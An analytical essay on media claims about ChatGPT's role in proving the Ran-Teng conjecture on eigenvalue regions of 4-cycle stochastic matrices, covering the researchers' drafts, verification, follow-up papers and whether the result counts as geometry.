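The drafts often don't show who wrote what. Schmitt marked passages in his paper as human or AI, but the Brussels drafts have no such labels. D skips part of a calculation with the words "as in the user's draft" and refers to a formula by its number in C. ChatGPT was evidently rewriting C, which the researchers had pasted in. But C corresponds to an earlier chat, so ChatGPT may have written much of the "user's draft" itself.

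### The missing chats

The researchers didn't keep their first chats, which were with ChatGPT-5.1. Transcripts 1 and 2 are later reruns with 5.2. VUB and SciTechDaily mention only 5.2, although the preprint credits both versions.

The session count in the coverage is misleading. Roya News reported that the proof came after seven sessions, but two of those are reconstructions, and the total does not include an unknown number of earlier chats. The researchers also do not describe any of the seven as the chat that produced draft A, the first complete attempt.

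This matters most for the claim that ChatGPT developed the structure of the proof. The surviving evidence is a rerun in which a newer model, ChatGPT-5.2, produced a roadmap from a setup prompt. The rerun is good evidence that ChatGPT-5.2 could suggest this approach when it had the target and the method. It doesn't show how quickly ChatGPT-5.1 found the approach, how many useless suggestions it made first, or whether the researchers gave it further hints. Readers also can't compare the prompts in the reruns with the original conversations.

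Even a complete set of chats would omit some of the human work, because the researchers could reject an idea, check a calculation on paper or decide what to ask next without typing any of it. The messages they did type are better evidence, but they can't show what ChatGPT would have done without those messages.

To better estimate how much ChatGPT did by itself, the researchers could have given it the conjecture in many fresh chats, without mentioning the 1946 method, and counted the correct proofs. They could then have added the method, and later the list of gaps, to see how much each helped. They weren't trying to measure autonomy in this way, and their case study gives no success rate. Results from a newer model would be harder to interpret, because it might have seen the published proof in its training data.

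### Which descriptions fit

Judging by the preprint, "independently", "on its own" and "autonomously" are wrong as descriptions of the whole project. People chose the target and the method before ChatGPT proposed anything, and they decided what counted as finished. By contrast, The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes a case in which the model improved a known bound in number theory in under two hours. Timothy Gowers, who gave it the problem, wrote, "I didn't even do anything clever with the prompts," and put his own mathematical contribution at zero.

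*AutoResearch AI* (2026) classifies AI's role more precisely, using five levels from purely human research (L0) to autonomous AI research (L4). At L1, people lead and AI assists. At L2, AI does substantial parts of the work, but people keep the authority to verify and accept the result. The Brussels proof belongs somewhere in these two levels. ChatGPT wrote long stretches of the argument, which suggests L2, but the researchers steered it in detail, which looks more like L1.

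VUB's claim that ChatGPT largely developed the structure of the proof is defensible if "structure" means the way the old method fits the new matrices. The phrase "with minimal human intervention" is defensible only if it refers just to the moment when ChatGPT wrote the roadmap, and the original of that chat no longer exists. SciTechDaily's "limited human input" is vaguer and so harder to refute, but it still poorly describes a project in which most of the published chats are about finding and fixing problems.

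SciTechDaily wrote that ChatGPT played a key role in "exploring possible approaches", but the surviving drafts all follow one approach, which the researchers had suggested. Adrien reported that ChatGPT supplied the architecture "after several dialogue sessions". The researchers say the architecture came early and the later sessions were mostly needed to make it correct.

Further down, VUB's release describes the work much more accurately, saying that the model generated "a substantial part" of the proof, while people were crucial for the final verification and for closing gaps. This omits the choice of target and method but is otherwise accurate. In May, Vagenende and colleagues wrote, even more cautiously, that they had developed the proof "with partial assistance from a large language model". If anything, that understates ChatGPT's contribution, but three of the paper's four authors had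 checked the proof or built it.

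## Whether the proof was sound, new and geometry

The proof is correct apart from a few harmless slips. It established a new theorem using an old method, and "geometry" is a poor name for the subject. The news reports said little about this except that people had checked the result.

### Who checked the proof

Verbeken and colleagues say that Verbeken, Vagenende and Guerry "reviewed and validated the final proof". Verbeken had built the proof with ChatGPT, so only the other two were reviewing someone else's work. All three knew the subject well, having studied a similar question about other matrices in *Eigenvalue regions and realising monotone stochastic matrices* (Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry, 2026). They first posted that paper in February 2025, and it later appeared in the journal that had published Ran and Teng's conjecture.

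One SciTechDaily reader suspected that ChatGPT had talked the researchers into believing the proof. The researchers say they checked every step it produced before using it. The proof relies on few outside results, mainly Jensen's and Karamata's inequalities, so a patient mathematics student could work through it. But all three people who checked it work in the same lab, and no outside mathematician is known to have checked it.

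The researchers did not attempt formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof line by line in a system such as Lean. They thought translating the argument about angles, the inequalities and the long algebra into the system's language would be too much extra work for a case study. They also point out that formal verification isn't quite absolute, because it depends on a small core program and people have found bugs in such programs.

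The three specialists who checked the thirteen-page proof missed at least one mistake, in the arctangent formula discussed in the previous section. The mistake is harmless, but a formal check would have caught it.

Formal verification also forces people to decide exactly what they are proving, and the researchers were careless about this in the preprint. They introduce the conjecture with the four staying probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem they gave to ChatGPT also allows 0 and 1, while the four drafts allow 0 but not 1.

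Allowing a staying probability of 1 would break the first step of the proof, which needs every state to have some chance of moving on, but the theorem would still be true. If the process can never leave one of the states, the ring is cut and the eigenvalues are the four staying probabilities, which are real. In their paper on rings of any size, Verbeken and Ginis prove that cutting a ring never adds a nonreal eigenvalue.

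At the other end of the range, the theorem allows G to be 0 and Conjecture 20 doesn't, so the theorem as stated doesn't quite contain the conjecture. The missing step is short. Only matrices with three staying probabilities of 0 have eigenvalues on the curve, and the conjecture excludes those matrices. The researchers prove everything needed for this step but never draw the conclusion.

### The mathematics after the headlines

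The separate mathematical paper the researchers had promised appeared on 7 May, about seven weeks after the press release. Its four authors wrote the preprint with Ginis, who is not an author of this paper. Vagenende and colleagues mention the language model in one short paragraph of the introduction, "only as a disclosure", and refer readers to the preprint for the rest. ChatGPT's name appears only in the reference list, in the preprint's title.

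People evidently did some of the rewriting. In one place the paper has "Ran en Teng", with the Dutch word for "and". In another it has "we become" instead of "we obtain", a common mistake among Dutch speakers because *bekomen* means "obtain". ChatGPT would be unlikely to make either mistake. The new version also drops the incorrect explanation in Lemma 2 that was still in the final draft.

The biggest change is in the proof of the converse, that every point of the region is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. In the last draft, one set of angles makes the total of the logarithms negative and another makes it positive, so some set in between must make it 0. This proves that a suitable matrix exists but doesn't give a formula for it.

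In May the researchers replaced the draft's argument with an idea from their own research. They used the fact, described earlier, that making a process lazier moves its eigenvalues straight towards 1. Mathematicians call this property of the region star-convexity, and Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry had already studied it in *Star-Convexity of the Eigenvalue Regions for Stochastic Matrices and Certain Subclasses* (2025).

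The newer argument also produces the matrix. If the process can stay put only in the first state, with probability 1/2, one eigenvalue is about 0.12 + 0.81i, as in the earlier example. Halving every state's chance of moving on changes the staying probabilities to 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and moves the eigenvalue exactly halfway to 1, to about 0.56 + 0.41i.

Verbeken and Ginis extended the result to all rings with three or more states, in a paper whose current version is dated 13 September. The extension takes more than replacing 4 with n. With five states that never delay the process, the eigenvalues are the corners of a regular pentagon, and two of them lie well to the left of the vertical axis. The theorem's first condition rules that out for four states.

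Five states also complicate the argument about angles. The angles of four arrows can add up only to one full turn, but those of five can add up to one turn or two. Each total produces its own region, and the regions overlap, so Verbeken and Ginis had to find which edges are on the outside. They followed each straight line that starts at 1. When regions for different numbers of turns meet the same line, the one with more turns reaches further along it. The complete outline above the horizontal axis alternates between straight segments and curved arcs, with one of each for three or four states, two of each for five or six, and so on.

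The researchers stress that their proofs don't rely on Karpelevich's theorem, whose original proof Verbeken and colleagues call "notoriously difficult". This makes the result easier to check, but it is less of a departure than it sounds, because the proof for four states doesn't rely on the theorem either. The researchers also used the theorem to decide what to prove, then rederived the slanted side of the triangle from Jensen's inequality.

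For four states, the general method gives the same formula, G = 0, without using Lemma 4, the step that had taken so much of the researchers' time. This is further evidence that the original theorem is right, because a mistake in that lemma would not have affected the general method. The check isn't independent, though, since Verbeken worked on both papers and the general proof develops the same idea.

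Verbeken and Ginis write that they developed the general argument independently but that it is "heavily indebted to the earlier result". They credit that result to its four human authors, and Verbeken thanks Vagenende in particular, as a colleague and friend.

They also suggest a use for the mathematics in chemical reactions that cycle through stages in one direction. For a three-stage cycle to oscillate with a decay rate of 1 and an angular frequency of 1/2, the fastest stage must run at a rate of at least 5/6, and rates of 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 are enough. If the reactions can also run backwards, no stage needs a total rate above 2/3. Ginis's grants also helped to fund *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains* (2026), which cites the work on rings and studies processes in which only two states involve chance.

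The press seems to have missed all of this. A search for the May paper's title found no news reports, and none are known about the paper on rings of any size. No journal version of the May paper has turned up, and Verbeken and Ginis were still citing it as a preprint in September. The news sites had reported on a case study in using ChatGPT, and the mathematics attracted no attention when the title didn't mention ChatGPT.

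### A new theorem by an old method

In VUB's release, Ginis said the work dispels a "misconception" about the creativity of language models. That depends on what was new about the proof.

The theorem was new, since nobody had proved Conjecture 20 or determined the exact region before. The proof was therefore also new, though some of its pieces were already in Ran and Teng's work.

The method was not new. Dmitriev and Dynkin had used it in 1946 to find the eigenvalue regions of row-stochastic matrices up to size 5×5. The slides *Eigenvalues of Doubly-Stochastic Matrices* (2017) give 1945 as the date of their earlier result about an area near the point 1 where eigenvalues cannot lie. An English translation of the 1946 paper appeared in 1972 in an appendix to a master's thesis at McGill University. The method may well have been in ChatGPT's training data.

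The preprint lists the classical template first among four limitations. The others are the recurring errors in early drafts, the slow technical steps and the reliance on a single, well-prepared problem.

Ginis is right if the misconception is that language models can only repeat what they have read. ChatGPT could not have copied a proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture, because nobody had published one. But many sceptics hold a more reasonable view, that a model can combine and adapt known ideas but can't come up with a really different one. The Brussels proof doesn't refute that view, and the first limitation in the preprint is close to what these sceptics would expect.

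The case could hardly have settled that argument, since the researchers suggested the 1946 method in their prompt. Even if ChatGPT had chosen it on its own, that would have shown good judgement more than originality.

A later paper from the same lab, *The Type III realisation conjecture of Kirkland and Šmigoc* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), contains a less predictable proof. It proves a different conjecture about row-stochastic matrices. Stephen Kirkland and Helena Šmigoc had described a way to build matrices with certain eigenvalues on the edge of the Karpelevich region, and conjectured that it was the only way.

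Verbeken and Ginis use a theorem of Dmitriev and Dynkin once, to limit which moves between states are possible. The rest of the proof is about networks. They treat each of the shortest loops in the matrix as a point and link two points if their loops share no state. Turán's theorem, a classic result about networks, limits the total weight of the links when no group of points above a certain size is completely linked. The eigenvalues make the total weight equal that limit, which is possible only if the loops are arranged as Kirkland and Šmigoc had predicted.

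They also found that the conjecture fails in one extreme case. Their smallest counterexample has five states. Two pairs of states each swap back and forth, and the fifth state leads into one of the pairs.

Turán's theorem is old too, but using it here is closer to a new method than anything in the Brussels proof. The paper contains no statement about AI, so it isn't evidence for or against ChatGPT's creativity.

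### Why "geometry" is a loose label

Eigenvalues of matrices belong to linear algebra. Mathematicians label their papers with codes from a shared subject classification, and both the May paper and the paper on rings of any size have the codes 15A18 (eigenvalues) and 15B51 (stochastic matrices). Codes beginning with 15 cover linear algebra and matrix theory. Geometry codes mostly begin with numbers in the low fifties. On arXiv, the May paper is listed under spectral theory, the branch of mathematics that studies eigenvalues and their generalisations, while the February preprint is listed under artificial intelligence.

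The label "geometry" has some basis, because the answer to the problem is a region that one can draw and the proof works with angles. Verbeken and colleagues call the approach of Dmitriev and Dynkin "a geometric method". The heading of Lemma 4 is "Geometry lemma" in the first two drafts and "geometry/algebra lemma" in the third and fourth. The later heading is fairer, because the proof of the lemma consists largely of a quadratic equation and several inequalities.

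The conjecture can also be restated as a real geometry problem. *Eigenvalues of doubly stochastic matrices in large orders* (2026) deals with matrices whose columns also sum to 1, and treats each row as a set of weights placed at points in the plane. The eigenvalue condition then determines each row's centre of mass.

The same idea works for four states in a ring. Each state has a point in the plane, and joining these points in order makes a quadrilateral around 0. Multiplying every corner by a nonreal number λ turns the quadrilateral and changes its size. The number λ is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix exactly when, for some quadrilateral, each corner lands on the side that leads to the next corner.

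For example, multiplying the square with corners 1, i, −1 and −i by 1/2 + i/2 turns it by 45 degrees and shrinks it, so that every corner lands in the middle of a side. Therefore 1/2 + i/2 is an eigenvalue, as the earlier calculation found. Multiplying by i/2 turns the square by 90 degrees and halves it, which moves the corner at 1 to i/2, inside the original square but not on a side. This is enough for an ordinary 4×4 row-stochastic matrix, which can mix all four corners, but not for a ring. The theorem shows that no other quadrilateral works for i/2 either.

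A journalist who explained the problem this way could reasonably have called it geometry. None of the articles explained it this way, and neither do the drafts. Someone who read only that ChatGPT had solved a "geometry problem" would probably have pictured ChatGPT studying a diagram of triangles and circles, perhaps for a hard school exercise. They might also have confused the result with those of the specialised AI systems that solve Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems, which the preprint mentions as earlier work by others.

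The researchers gave ChatGPT a table of probabilities, a formula and a theorem to prove. The region came from the formula, and most of the difficult work was algebra, so "algebra" would have been a more accurate word for the headline.
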